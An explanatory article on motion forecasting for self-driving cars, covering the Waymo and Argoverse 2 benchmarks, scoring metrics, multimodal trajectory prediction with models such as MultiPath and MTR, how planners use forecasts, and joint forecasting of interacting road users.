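# Motion prediction for autonomous vehicles

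## What a self-driving car has to forecast

Motion prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where other road users will be over the next several seconds. A self-driving car needs these estimates because stopping and steering take time. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and is 30 m from a driveway where another car is creeping out. The other driver may pull out, wait, or roll forward and stop with the front of the car in the lane. At its present speed, the self-driving car will reach the driveway in two seconds. It can stop before the driveway if it immediately brakes at 3.75 m/s², which its passengers would notice. If it holds its speed for one more second to see what the other driver does, it will need to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is close to emergency braking.

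Braking this way at every occupied driveway would make the car slow and unpleasant to ride in, and would surprise the drivers behind it. So the car has to act on an estimate of what the other driver will do. It can't see that driver's intention, and its own behavior can change it. For example, a driver who sees the self-driving car slow down may take this as an invitation to go.

Researchers call the self-driving car the ego car, and any moving road user, such as a car, truck, cyclist or pedestrian, an agent. A forecast is usually a trajectory, a sequence of future positions at fixed time steps. The forecast's horizon is how far into the future it extends. The forecaster is the program that produces forecasts, today nearly always a neural network.

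### Between perception and planning

The usual design divides the driving software into stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The forecaster uses that list to predict the objects' trajectories. The planner chooses the ego car's path and speed, and a controller carries out the plan. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, describes the forecasts as constraints on the planner. In the driveway scene, if the forecast puts the other car in the lane two seconds from now, the planner cannot hold the present speed.

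The forecaster takes in the recent tracks of the agents, a detailed map, and the state of the traffic lights. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset built at the self-driving company Waymo. Each track in it records an agent's position, heading, size and velocity ten times a second, and flags the moments when the sensors had no view of the agent. The map includes lane centres and boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps.

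Ettinger and colleagues also measured how much each input improves the forecasts. They trained a simple recurrent network to make six forecasts per agent and measured the average distance over 8 s between a vehicle's true path and the closest forecast. This error was 2.63 m when the network used only the agent's own past. Adding the map reduced it to 1.54 m, and adding features for the influence of neighbouring agents reduced it to 1.36 m. Adding traffic lights reduced it only to 1.34 m, perhaps because the movement of the other cars already indicates most of what the lights show.

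### The standard task

Two public benchmarks dominate research on forecasting. The larger is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. According to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026), it now has about 487,000 training scenes, each with 1.1 s of history and 8 s of future, and requires six trajectories per agent, each with a confidence. About 89,000 more scenes are used for validation and testing. Waymo's task page, *Motion Prediction*, specifies up to eight agents to forecast per scene and 16 positions per trajectory, half a second apart. Waymo does not release the true futures of the test scenes. For the creeping car, a forecaster would receive 11 past states, the map and the surrounding traffic, and would return 96 future positions and six confidences.

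Ettinger and colleagues chose the scenes by searching a much larger store of recordings for merges, lane changes, turns across traffic and close encounters, and they preferred to score agents that did not go straight at constant speed. The results therefore describe difficult traffic and are weak evidence about routine driving. The scenes are also less varied than their number suggests. Waymo cuts the training scenes out of 20-second recordings, at seven starting points in each, so the 487,000 scenes come from roughly 70,000 recordings and many of them overlap. All the recordings come from six US cities, which *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists as San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle.

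The other benchmark is Argoverse 2 (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), developed largely at Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed. It gives the forecaster a longer past to work from and a shorter future to predict.

| | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | about 487,000 | about 200,000 (of 250,000 in all) |
| History | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Horizon | 8 s | 6 s |
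| Agents to forecast, main task | up to 8 per scene | 1 per scene |
| Kinds of agent | vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Traffic lights in the input | yes | no |
| Cities | 6, all in the US | 6, all in the US |

The main task in both benchmarks is to forecast each agent separately. This produces a marginal forecast, which gives one agent's possible futures with everyone else's averaged out. Waymo also runs a companion task, *Interaction Prediction*, which requires a joint forecast of two interacting agents, where the two futures must be consistent with each other.

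### Why extrapolation fails

The simplest forecaster assumes that all road users keep their current speed and direction. This works well over a very short horizon but quickly becomes inaccurate over a longer one. If a car travelling at 15 m/s begins to brake at 3 m/s², its distance from the constant-speed forecast after *t* seconds is ½ · 3 · *t*², or 1.5 m after 1 s, 13.5 m after 3 s and 37.5 m after 5 s. The car has then stopped, but its forecast position keeps moving at 15 m/s, so the gap reaches 82.5 m after 8 s. The error is reversed for a creeping car that speeds up, because the forecast position falls behind the car.

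Constant-speed forecasts also do badly on the benchmarks. For vehicles in the Waymo data, they were off by 11.0 m on average over 8 s, and 95% of them counted as misses under Waymo's criterion. The comparison with neural networks is somewhat unfair to this method, because Ettinger and colleagues selected against constant-speed agents, and because the method made one guess and the networks made six. Wilson and colleagues report that, with one guess each on Argoverse 2 vehicles, the constant-speed forecast ended 17.44 m from the true position after 6 s and a simple recurrent network's forecast ended 8.28 m away. The single best guess from the winner of the 2022 Argoverse competition, scored on the full test set, ended 4.61 m away.

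With six guesses, the winner's closest trajectory ended 1.36 m from the true endpoint. Some of that gain is automatic, because extra guesses can't make the closest one worse. But much of it arises because an agent has several distinct possible futures, or modes, such as turning left and going straight. Researchers call a forecast that covers them multimodal. (Elsewhere, the word refers to several kinds of sensor.) A forecaster that must give one answer for the creeping car can pick a mode and risk being entirely wrong, or average "pulls out" and "waits" into a slow roll that the driver wouldn't choose in either case.

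Earlier systems tried to improve on extrapolation by classifying the manoeuvre and then drawing a trajectory to match. Some used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen state from a series of observations, to classify the manoeuvre. Yao notes that engineers had to write the list of manoeuvres by hand and that the parameters were hard to tune for dense city traffic. Large datasets made it possible to learn the behaviour directly, and nearly all current forecasters do so.

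### Three sources of uncertainty

The first source of uncertainty is the other person's hidden intention. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about the goal, such as whether a driver means to go now, from uncertainty about the execution, since two drivers with the same goal will pull out at different speeds. More training data eliminates neither, because the same past can lead to different futures. Watching for longer does help, because a car that has just stopped rolling is more likely to wait.

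Gaps in what the forecaster has learned are a separate source of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues give the example of a construction site with a layout that never appeared in training. Missing inputs, or a network too small to capture the relevant patterns, also create this uncertainty. If the car in the driveway is towing a boat, and few training scenes contain trailers, a forecaster may produce six trajectories that are sensible for a car without a trailer. In principle, more and better-chosen data can reduce this uncertainty.

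Finally, perception may be wrong or blocked. A hedge may hide the driveway until late, or the tracker may report a stationary car as moving. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing forecasters with simulated tracking errors. Map errors are as dangerous. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a forecaster that correctly expects a vehicle to follow its lane, but noise has led the mapping software to draw a sharp turn in that lane. The forecaster then predicts the false turn with high confidence.

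The standard benchmarks largely leave out this last source. Ettinger and colleagues produced the Waymo tracks offline, with software that had ample computing time and could use sensor data from both before and after a given moment. They chose this method so that researchers could concentrate on behaviour. On the road, a forecaster has only the noisier tracks that the ego car can compute in real time, so its benchmark score probably overstates how well it will perform.

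### How researchers score a forecast

Four scores recur throughout the literature, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose the creeping car is moving at 1 m/s, and a forecaster predicts three trajectories for the next 3 s. (The benchmarks allow six, but three keep the arithmetic short.) The car then rolls forward 2 m and stops. All motion is along one straight line, and the table gives the distance travelled.

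| | Confidence | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: pulls out | 0.5 | 2 m | 6 m | 12 m | 5.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Forecast: waits | 0.3 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 1.7 m | 2.0 m |
| Forecast: stops halfway | 0.2 | 1.3 m | 2.3 m | 2.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
| What happened | | 1 m | 2 m | 2 m | | |

The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the average distance between the true path and the closest forecast trajectory. If xₖ(t) is the position in trajectory k at time step t, y(t) is the true position and there are T steps, then

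minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₖ(t) − y(t)‖

Here it is 0.4 m. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, compares only the last positions:

minFDE = minₖ ‖xₖ(T) − y(T)‖

Here it is 0.6 m. Benchmarks average both over all the agents they score.

The miss rate is the share of agents for which no predicted trajectory ends close enough to the true endpoint. Argoverse 2 allows an error of up to 2 m. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the agent's heading, which grows with the forecast horizon and the agent's initial speed. It extends 6 m ahead and behind and 3 m to each side for a fast car at 8 s, but only 1 m ahead and behind and 0.5 m to each side for the creeping car at 3 s. "Stops halfway" ends inside the smaller rectangle, so the example is not a miss.

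This forecaster does well on all three scores, although it gave the highest confidence to a future that did not happen and the lowest to the one that did. A planner that trusted those confidences would have braked hard for a car that was about to stop. Ettinger and colleagues proposed mean average precision (mAP) to address this weakness. It sorts all forecasts in the test set by confidence and works down the list, counting a trajectory as a hit if it ends inside its agent's rectangle and as a false alarm otherwise. The score is the area under the curve of precision (the share of forecasts so far that are hits) against recall (the share of agents hit so far). If the test set held only the creeping car, the hit would come third on the list, after two false alarms, and the score would be 1/3. If the confidences of "pulls out" and "stops halfway" were swapped, the hit would come first and the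 score would be 1, while minADE, minFDE and the miss rate would not change.

Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP, which differs from ordinary mAP when two trajectories for the same agent both end inside the rectangle. Ordinary mAP treats the less confident one as a false alarm, while soft mAP ignores it. Waymo computes the score separately for eight shapes of path, so that rare U-turns count as much as driving straight, and then averages over types of agent and over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 s. The best result that Knoche and colleagues report on the Waymo test set is a soft mAP of 0.50, with a miss rate of 9%. They had to select the six trajectories specifically to maximize soft mAP, because a different selection gives the smallest distances.

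### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The scores above come from open-loop tests, in which the system receives recorded traffic that its actions cannot change. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes these tests as cheap and repeatable, but says they cannot measure errors that build up over time, interaction between agents, or the ability to recover from a mistake. Suppose that in the recording of the driveway scene, a human driver kept going at 15 m/s and the creeping car waited. An open-loop test can check whether a forecaster expected the wait, but it cannot show what the creeping driver would have done if the approaching car had slowed down.

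In a closed-loop test, the system drives in simulation or on a road, and each decision changes the situation in which it makes the next one. If the car drifts slightly too close to the kerb, the system has to continue from there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts this with an open-loop test, which scores the system in situations that a human expert got into rather than ones it got into itself.

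Other road users are difficult to simulate. If a program controls them, they can react to the ego car but may behave unrealistically. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego car drives freely in a simulator while the other agents repeat the paths that real vehicles took. Their motion is realistic, but they do not respond to the ego car, so if it brakes where the recorded car did not, a vehicle behind may drive into it. Closed-loop tests are also resource-intensive, and their results vary a good deal from run to run, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) points out. For these reasons, open-loop scores remain in wide use, though researchers dispute how closely they track driving quality.

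### Four views

Researchers and companies hold four main views on how much the ego car's behaviour should depend on an explicit forecast and what that forecast should contain.

- Forecast several futures for each road user, with probabilities, and let the planner weigh them. Most teams that compete on the main Waymo and Argoverse tasks work this way, and Knoche and colleagues defend a version in which the probabilities come first and the benchmark scores second.
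- Forecast everyone together, including how they will react to the ego car. Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo argue that merges, lane changes and turns across traffic require this, and Wang and colleagues, several of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, favour forecasts that depend on the ego car's own plan.
- Train one system to go from sensor data to driving, without a separate forecast for a planner to read. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known holders, although Yao observes that competitive systems of this kind usually keep forecasting as an intermediate task.
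- Limit the ego car's speed and distances so that safety does not rest on guessing correctly. The driver-assistance company Mobileye takes this approach in its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, as does Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which computes every position that another vehicle could physically and legally reach.

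## First view: forecast several futures for each road user, then plan

The first view keeps the software's usual stages. A separate forecaster gives the planner a few possible futures, with weights, for each nearby road user.

The training data come already labelled, because a car that records traffic also records what each road user did next. Engineers can score the forecaster on recordings held back from training, without putting a car on the road, and can replace it with any other that returns a list in the same format. If the ego car brakes hard for a car that never leaves its driveway, they can also check whether the forecaster gave "pulls out" too much probability or the planner overreacted to a reasonable forecast.

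Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that Waymo uses a modular structure so that its engineers can test each component thoroughly before combining them. They also report that Apollo, an open-source driving platform, began with simple predictors, such as one for vehicles that stay in a single lane, and later added more advanced models for pedestrians and for interacting vehicles.

In *MultiPath* (2019), Chai, Sapp and colleagues at Waymo argued that a forecaster should produce a small set of weighted trajectories that covers the likely outcomes, along with a formula for the probability of any trajectory. A planner can use the set to prepare for a particular event, such as another car cutting in, and the formula to compute the risk of a collision at a given place and time. Many forecasters of that period instead drew random samples of the future. Chai and colleagues objected that such a system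 can give different answers for the same scene, and that nobody knows how many samples it takes to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will jaywalk.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Suppose a road forks, and half the cars end up 10 m to the left of the centre and half 10 m to the right. If a network has to give a single position, *c* metres from the centre, its expected squared error is

½(c − 10)² + ½(c + 10)² = c² + 100

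If a car is equally likely to end up at either of two points 20 m apart, a single forecast has an expected squared error of 100 m² at the midpoint and 200 m² at either point. Training on squared error therefore moves the forecast to the midpoint, where there may be a traffic island, a problem called mode averaging. Training on plain distance is little better, because every point on the line between the two has the same expected error of 10 m.

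Chai and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic traffic at a three-way junction, where cars went left, straight on or right with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A network that made one forecast predicted the mean of the paths. MultiPath, which made three forecasts, recovered the paths and their probabilities.

On Waymo's own recordings, predicting several trajectories improved coverage but did not make the most probable forecast more accurate. The single-forecast network and MultiPath's most probable trajectory were both off by 1.17 m on average over 6 s, while the closest of MultiPath's five most probable trajectories was off by 0.58 m.

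### How a forecaster reads the scene

Early neural forecasters took in a picture of the scene from above, with roads and vehicles in different colours, and processed it with networks designed for images. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaced the picture with short line segments. A lane boundary becomes a chain of segments, each described by a list of numbers giving its start, end, type and the chain it belongs to. An agent's past track also becomes a chain, with one segment per 0.1 s. VectorNet's forecasts were as accurate as those of the image-based version or better, with over 70% fewer parameters and about a tenth of the computation. Most later forecasters use the same representation.

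MTR (Motion Transformer) is a good example of how the rest works, because competition winners followed its design for several years. *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported first place on both of Waymo's forecasting leaderboards. To forecast the car creeping out of the driveway, MTR first moves the origin of its coordinates to that car. It then takes the tracks of the surrounding agents and the 768 nearest pieces of the map, each up to about 10 m long. A small network encodes each track and each piece as 256 numbers.

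The descriptions then exchange information through attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer networks that also underlie language models. From each item *i* the network computes three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The new description of item *i* is a weighted sum of the values of the others:

new descriptionᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

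The weight is large when *i*'s query matches *j*'s key, and training determines what counts as a match. After several rounds, the creeping car's description can reflect the lane its driver would turn into and the ego car approaching at 15 m/s.

In MTR, each item attends only to its 16 nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues reasoned that nearby relations matter most, such as the one between parallel lanes when a driver might change lanes. With 512 pieces of map, the restriction raised mAP from 0.328 to 0.339, and with 768 pieces, unrestricted attention ran out of memory. MTR also makes a rough single forecast for every agent and adds it to the descriptions, so that the forecast for the creeping car can reflect where the others are heading. This raised mAP from 0.323 to 0.344. Both experiments used a fifth of the training data.

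The details of this stage may matter less than the effort spent on them suggests. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) compared a separate encoder for each kind of input (map, tracks, traffic lights) with one shared encoder. The shared encoder did best among small networks, and the choice made little difference among large ones. The paper also describes the input as a limitation, since a list of positions and speeds omits cues such as the angle of a car's wheels. This kind of forecaster therefore gets the same input whether or not a driver in the driveway has already turned the wheel.

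### Anchors, goals and queries

The decoder, the second half of the forecaster, has to produce futures that differ from one another. MultiPath did this with anchors, which are fixed trajectories that serve as templates. Chai and colleagues used k-means clustering to group similar training trajectories and took each group's average as an anchor, giving 16 or 64 anchors depending on the version. For each agent, the network estimates a probability for every anchor and a correction to the anchor's position at every time step. For example, it might bend a gentle left-turn anchor to fit the actual road.

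The weakness is that the anchors are the same in every scene. An anchor that goes straight on at 20 m/s is useless for the creeping car. *MultiPath++* (2021) points out that most anchors fit any particular scene badly, so a forecaster needs many of them and discards most.

Other methods, including TNT and DenseTNT, start with the destination. They spread candidate endpoints over the map, estimate how likely each is, and then predict a trajectory to each of the best ones. This suits traffic, where much of the uncertainty is about where a driver is going. Shi and colleagues object that accuracy depends on how densely the candidates cover the map, and that dense coverage takes a lot of memory and computation.

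MultiPath++ and Wayformer instead use learned queries, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training, with no fixed place on the map. The decoder combines each query with information from the scene, which Wayformer does by attention, and turns the result into one trajectory. The predicted futures can therefore adapt to each scene. According to Shi and colleagues, training is slow and the predictions drift towards the most common behaviours, because nothing ties a query to a particular kind of future.

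MTR combines the three ideas. Shi and colleagues clustered the endpoints of the training trajectories into 64 intention points and gave each point its own learned query. In each of the decoder's six layers, the queries exchange information, and then each one gathers details from the agents and from the 128 pieces of map closest to its current trajectory. The layer then predicts a new trajectory, which the next layer uses to select the closest pieces of map again. For the creeping car, a query whose point lies 40 m down the road to the left might begin with a path that cuts across the verge and end with one that follows the lane.

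In a test without the later refinements, these queries reached an mAP of 0.306, compared with 0.263 for queries not tied to points. Some of that gain may come from having more queries, because the test used only six of the untied kind. MTR uses the same points in every scene. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) modifies it so that the points for vehicles depend on the scene.

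### Training on one outcome

Training a forecaster to predict several futures is difficult because each recording shows only the one that happened. The creeping car either pulled out or did not, and the training data don't include the alternative.

Most forecasters describe the future as a Gaussian mixture. For each of K trajectories, the decoder gives a probability πₖ and, at each time step *t*, a bell-shaped distribution N with centre μₖ(t) and spread Sₖ(t). The probability density of a complete path *y* is then

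p(y) = Σₖ πₖ Πₜ N(y(t); μₖ(t), Sₖ(t))

Chai and colleagues interpret πₖ as uncertainty about the driver's goal and Sₖ as uncertainty about how the driver will carry it out. The product over time steps treats deviations at different moments within one mode as independent. This is unrealistic, since a driver who is ahead of the forecast at 2 s will nearly always be ahead at 2.1 s, but it allows the network to produce all the time steps at once.

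The obvious way to train such a model is to maximize the likelihood of what happened, which means minimizing −log p(y). In practice this tends to end in mode collapse, where all K trajectories become nearly the same. At the fork, suppose the forecaster has two equally probable trajectories that end 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right of the centre. Both have a spread of 10 m, which a single bell curve would need to cover the two branches. When a car ends up 10 m to the right, the right-hand trajectory accounts for 55% of the probability density at that point and the left-hand one for 45%. Likelihood training corrects each trajectory in proportion to its share. Over many cars, half going each way, the right-hand trajectory is therefore drawn to 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 m to the right, where it already is. The two trajectories can separate only as their spreads slowly shrink.

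Winner-takes-all training avoids this by correcting only the trajectory closest to what happened. If k* is the number of that trajectory, the loss is

L = −log πₖ* − Σₜ log N(y(t); μₖ*(t), Sₖ*(t))

The first term raises the winning trajectory's probability, and the second moves that trajectory towards the true path. At the fork, each car affects only the trajectory on the side it takes, so the two trajectories move steadily to 10 m on either side.

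If the winner is the predicted trajectory closest to the true path, a poorly initialized trajectory may never win and so never improve. When Chai and colleagues trained five trajectories this way at the synthetic junction, only one or two were ever used, whichever of several initializations and learning rates they tried. MultiPath instead picks the trajectory with the nearest fixed anchor, and MTR the one with the nearest intention point, so every anchor or intention point that matches some of the data gets trained.

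Shi and colleagues tested both rules in MTR. With 64 queries, choosing by intention point gave much better mAP and miss rates. With only six, the fixed points were too sparse, and choosing by predicted trajectory gave fewer misses. On the Waymo validation set, the six-query version trained by predicted trajectory had a lower minFDE than the standard 64-query version (1.04 m against 1.23 m) but a much worse mAP (0.325 against 0.416).

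Winner-takes-all training also makes the probabilities of individual trajectories hard to interpret. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) shows that the part of the loss that moves the trajectories is essentially k-means clustering, since the best position for each trajectory is the average of the outcomes it wins. K-means set to 64 groups produces 64 even if drivers have only four real options, so a single behaviour such as "turn right" is split among many neighbouring trajectories, each with a small part of its probability.

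### From 64 trajectories to six

Forecasters start with 64 trajectories because a large number makes training more stable and covers more possible futures. The benchmarks accept six, and a planner with limited time may need fewer, so a further step shortens the list.

Keeping only the six most probable trajectories works badly because most of them can be versions of the same behaviour. Suppose 25 of the creeping car's 64 trajectories are right turns, each with a probability of 2%, and five are versions of waiting, each with a probability of 10%. Turning right and waiting are equally likely, but the six most probable trajectories are five versions of waiting and one right turn.

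MTR uses non-maximum suppression. It keeps the most probable trajectory, deletes all others that end within 2.5 m of it, and repeats until it has six. This removes the duplicates, but in the example the right turn it keeps still has a probability of only 2%, and the wait 10%.

Wayformer merges trajectories instead. It picks the trajectory whose endpoint has the most total probability within 2.3 m, makes it the centre of a group, and repeats this with the remaining trajectories. A few rounds similar to k-means then replace each centre with the weighted average of its group. In the example, merging adds up the probabilities of the right turns, which together are as likely as waiting.

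Wu and colleagues compared these methods on three forecasters trained to produce 64 trajectories. They also tested a version trained to produce only as many trajectories as the final list contains. The table gives the minFDE in metres on Waymo data for a final list of five.

| Forecaster | Most probable five | Suppression | Merging | Trained for five directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, variant without fixed points | 6.3 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
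| EMP, a lightweight forecaster | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Wayformer | 11.0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

These errors are several times larger than the published ones for the same families of forecaster, so only the differences between columns mean much. Shi and colleagues had also found the MTR variant hard to train with many queries. Still, merging did clearly better in all three cases. It more than halved Wayformer's minFDE compared with suppression, but raised its miss rate from 68% to 76%. The higher miss rate may be partly due to mode averaging on a small scale, since an average of several trajectories can fall between two real options.

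Knoche and colleagues choose the final six in a separate optimization. They sample many endpoints from the forecaster's whole distribution. To maximize soft mAP, they pick the endpoint that would count as a hit for the largest share of the samples, use that share as its confidence, remove the samples it hits, and repeat. To minimize minFDE, they adjust six points to minimize the average distance from a sample to its nearest point.

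When Knoche and colleagues applied this to MTR without retraining it, the first procedure raised mAP on the validation set from 0.415 to 0.480, and the second lowered minFDE from 1.24 m to 1.06 m. Gains that large without new training suggest that MTR's original selection failed to use much of what the network had learned. The procedures are too slow for a car as they stand, because they were designed for evaluation.

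### From MTR to 2026

MTR and its descendants won Waymo's forecasting challenge three years running. *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) lists an mAP of 0.413 for MTR in 2022, 0.433 for MTR++ in 2023 and 0.486 for MTR v3 in 2024, while the miss rate fell from 13.5% to 11.0%. Part of the rise in mAP comes from MTR v3 combining several networks and using lidar data, whereas the MTR figure is for a single network.

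MTR's decoder produces all the trajectories at once. To keep them distinct, *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) produces them in order, so that each new trajectory depends on those before it. If the first trajectory for the creeping car is a right turn, the second can be something else. The forecaster therefore produces only six trajectories from the start, with no suppression or merging.

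The training rule also changed. Among the trajectories that come close enough to the true path, the earliest in the sequence wins, even if a later one is slightly closer. The others receive low confidence, which discourages duplicates and moves the most likely futures to the front of the sequence. Compared with ordinary winner-takes-all training of the same network, the new rule raised soft mAP from 0.414 to 0.423 and lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, but it also increased minFDE from 1.15 m to 1.19 m.

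These gains are small, but the method has a larger advantage when the list is very short. Going from six trajectories to three lowered its soft mAP only from 0.456 to 0.451, while QCNet, an established forecaster that uses the same scene encoder, dropped from 0.451 to 0.421.

Knoche and colleagues returned to the plain mixture likelihood, using it to replace the winner-takes-all loss in DONUT, a model that handles both an agent's past and its future with one decoder and no separate encoder. The model did not collapse in any way that hurt its scores. With trajectories selected for each metric, likelihood training gave an mAP of 0.489 on the validation set, against 0.474 for winner-takes-all. A version with separate mixture weights for every time step reached 0.505, but its components no longer represent complete trajectories, so a planner that needs them would have to recover them another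 way.

The final model reached a soft mAP of 0.50 on the Waymo test set, while the best combination of several networks in the comparison reached 0.48. With trajectories selected for distance instead, the same model had the best minFDE, 1.03 m, but a soft mAP of only 0.165. Without selection, the original DONUT loss still had the lowest minFDE of the three. These results make likelihood training a serious competitor again, and its tendency to collapse is weaker than its reputation, at least in a large modern network. However, the evidence comes from a single dataset, and early trials on Argoverse 2 suggested that the version with separate weights memorizes the training data there.

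### How a planner uses the list

The simplest planners generate candidate paths for the ego car, use the forecasts to remove those that would probably lead to a collision, and pick the best of the rest. More refined planners weigh the futures by their probabilities.

In the scoring example, the forecast for the creeping car gave "pulls out" a probability of 0.5, "waits" 0.3 and "stops halfway" 0.2. The ego car would reach the driveway in 2 s, when the three trajectories put the other car 6 m, 0 m and 2.3 m further forward. If the other car's front enters the ego car's lane after 2.7 m and each forecast has a spread of 0.5 m, the probability that it is in the lane is almost 1 for "pulls out", almost 0 for "waits" and 21% for "stops halfway". The total probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.21, or about 54%. Chai and colleagues wanted the mixture formula to allow this kind of calculation.

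The ego car can brake at once at 3.75 m/s². It can hold its speed for a second and watch, after which it would need 7.5 m/s² to stop in time. Or it can ease off at 1.5 m/s² for that second. It would then be travelling at 13.5 m/s with 15.75 m left, and would need about 5.8 m/s². Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 4 to braking at once. Easing off costs 1 if the other car stays out of the lane and 10 if it enters, and holding speed costs 0 or 20. If one second of watching is enough to show what the other driver is doing, the expected penalties are:

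| Chance that the other car enters the lane | Brake at once | Ease off, then decide | Hold speed, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 1.5 | **1.0** |
| 20% | 4 | **2.8** | 4.0 |
| 54% | **4** | 5.9 | 10.8 |

The best action changes twice, at about 9% and 33%. A planner with only one forecast could not make this choice, and would either brake at every driveway or hold its speed wherever the most likely future was "waits". Wu and colleagues warn that many improbable futures can make a planner brake abruptly in ordinary traffic. In this example, a few spurious "pulls out" trajectories that raised the total from 5% to 10% would be enough to slow the car.

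Zhou and colleagues say a planner needs only the relative ranking of the futures, and they don't require the confidences to add up to one. A ranking is enough to decide which futures to check first, but not to make the choice in the table. There, "waits" ranks above "pulls out" whether the chance of pulling out is 5% or 20%, but the best action differs.

Every extra future also takes planning time, and Zhou and colleagues report that many industrial systems pass no more than three per agent to the planner. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Six futures for each of eight agents give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. Because the forecaster predicts each agent's futures separately, some of these combinations could never happen.

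## Second view: forecast everyone together, including reactions to the car

A planner that receives a separate forecast for each road user cannot account for how the ego car will affect them. Each forecast averages over everything the ego car might do, and the planner must fit a path around futures it treats as fixed. This does little harm in light traffic, but in dense traffic it can leave the planner with no path for the ego car to take.

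### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause studied a robot that had to cross a crowd of pedestrians. Once the crowd was dense enough, the planner rated every way forward unsafe, and the robot stopped or made needless detours. They called this the freezing robot problem.

A car joining a busy road can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the traffic moves at 15 m/s with 18 m between one car and the next. The ego car is 4.5 m long and its planner requires 10 m clear in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 24.5 m. If the forecaster predicts that every car will hold its speed, the forecast will contain no such gap, and the ego car will wait at the end of the slip road until the traffic thins. A human driver would signal and edge over. If the driver behind then slowed by 1.5 m/s for a little over four seconds, the gap would grow by the missing 6.5 m.

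Researchers usually blamed freezing on uncertainty. When a forecaster only extrapolates, the region where each pedestrian might be grows every second, until the regions together cover the floor. So researchers built more accurate models of individual pedestrians, or limited how much uncertainty the planner had to account for. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that neither approach can solve the problem in general. Suppose the planner knows exactly where each of *n* people will walk. The cost of a robot path *f* is then c(f, z₁, …, zₙ), where z₁ to zₙ are the people's fixed paths. Each extra person blocks more of a room of fixed size, so the cost of the best remaining path grows without limit as *n* increases. Uncertainty only enlarges the blocked area.

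If even a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it has to go all the way around them, although they would have let it through. In one of Trautman's test runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

The argument depends on the paths staying the same whatever the robot does. A forecast that included how people make room for one another would escape it, and Trautman proposed to build one. He first considered forecasting the crowd for a given robot path, on the assumption that everyone gives way to it. He rejected this because it credits the robot with full control of the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Instead, he treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecast everyone together:

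p(f, f₁, …, fₙ | observations) ∝ ψ(f, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f | observations) · Πᵢ p(fᵢ | observations)

The factors after ψ are separate forecasts for the robot and for each person. The interaction term ψ uses the function 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where *d* is the distance between two agents, *h* sets how much space they keep, and α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99, the function is 0.01 when two agents are in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart. This makes joint futures with a collision very improbable, while those in which both agents bend their paths a little remain. The robot follows its own part of the most probable joint future. If someone does not make room, new observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

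Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people driving the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, but weaker evidence for relying on cooperation as much on a road, because a pedestrian can stop within a step and a driver at 15 m/s cannot.

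### Joint and marginal forecasts

Separate forecasts also contradict one another. Suppose two cars approach a point where their lanes merge. Each time, one goes first and the other yields, and each car goes first half the time.

| Outcome | Separate forecasts, multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 25% | 0% |
| A goes, B yields | 25% | 50% |
| B goes, A yields | 25% | 50% |
| Both yield | 25% | 0% |

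Both marginal forecasts are correct, since each car goes half the time. The error comes from multiplying them, so better marginal forecasts can't remove it. An ego car following car A would plan for a 25% chance of a collision ahead and a 25% chance of a standoff, though neither ever happens.

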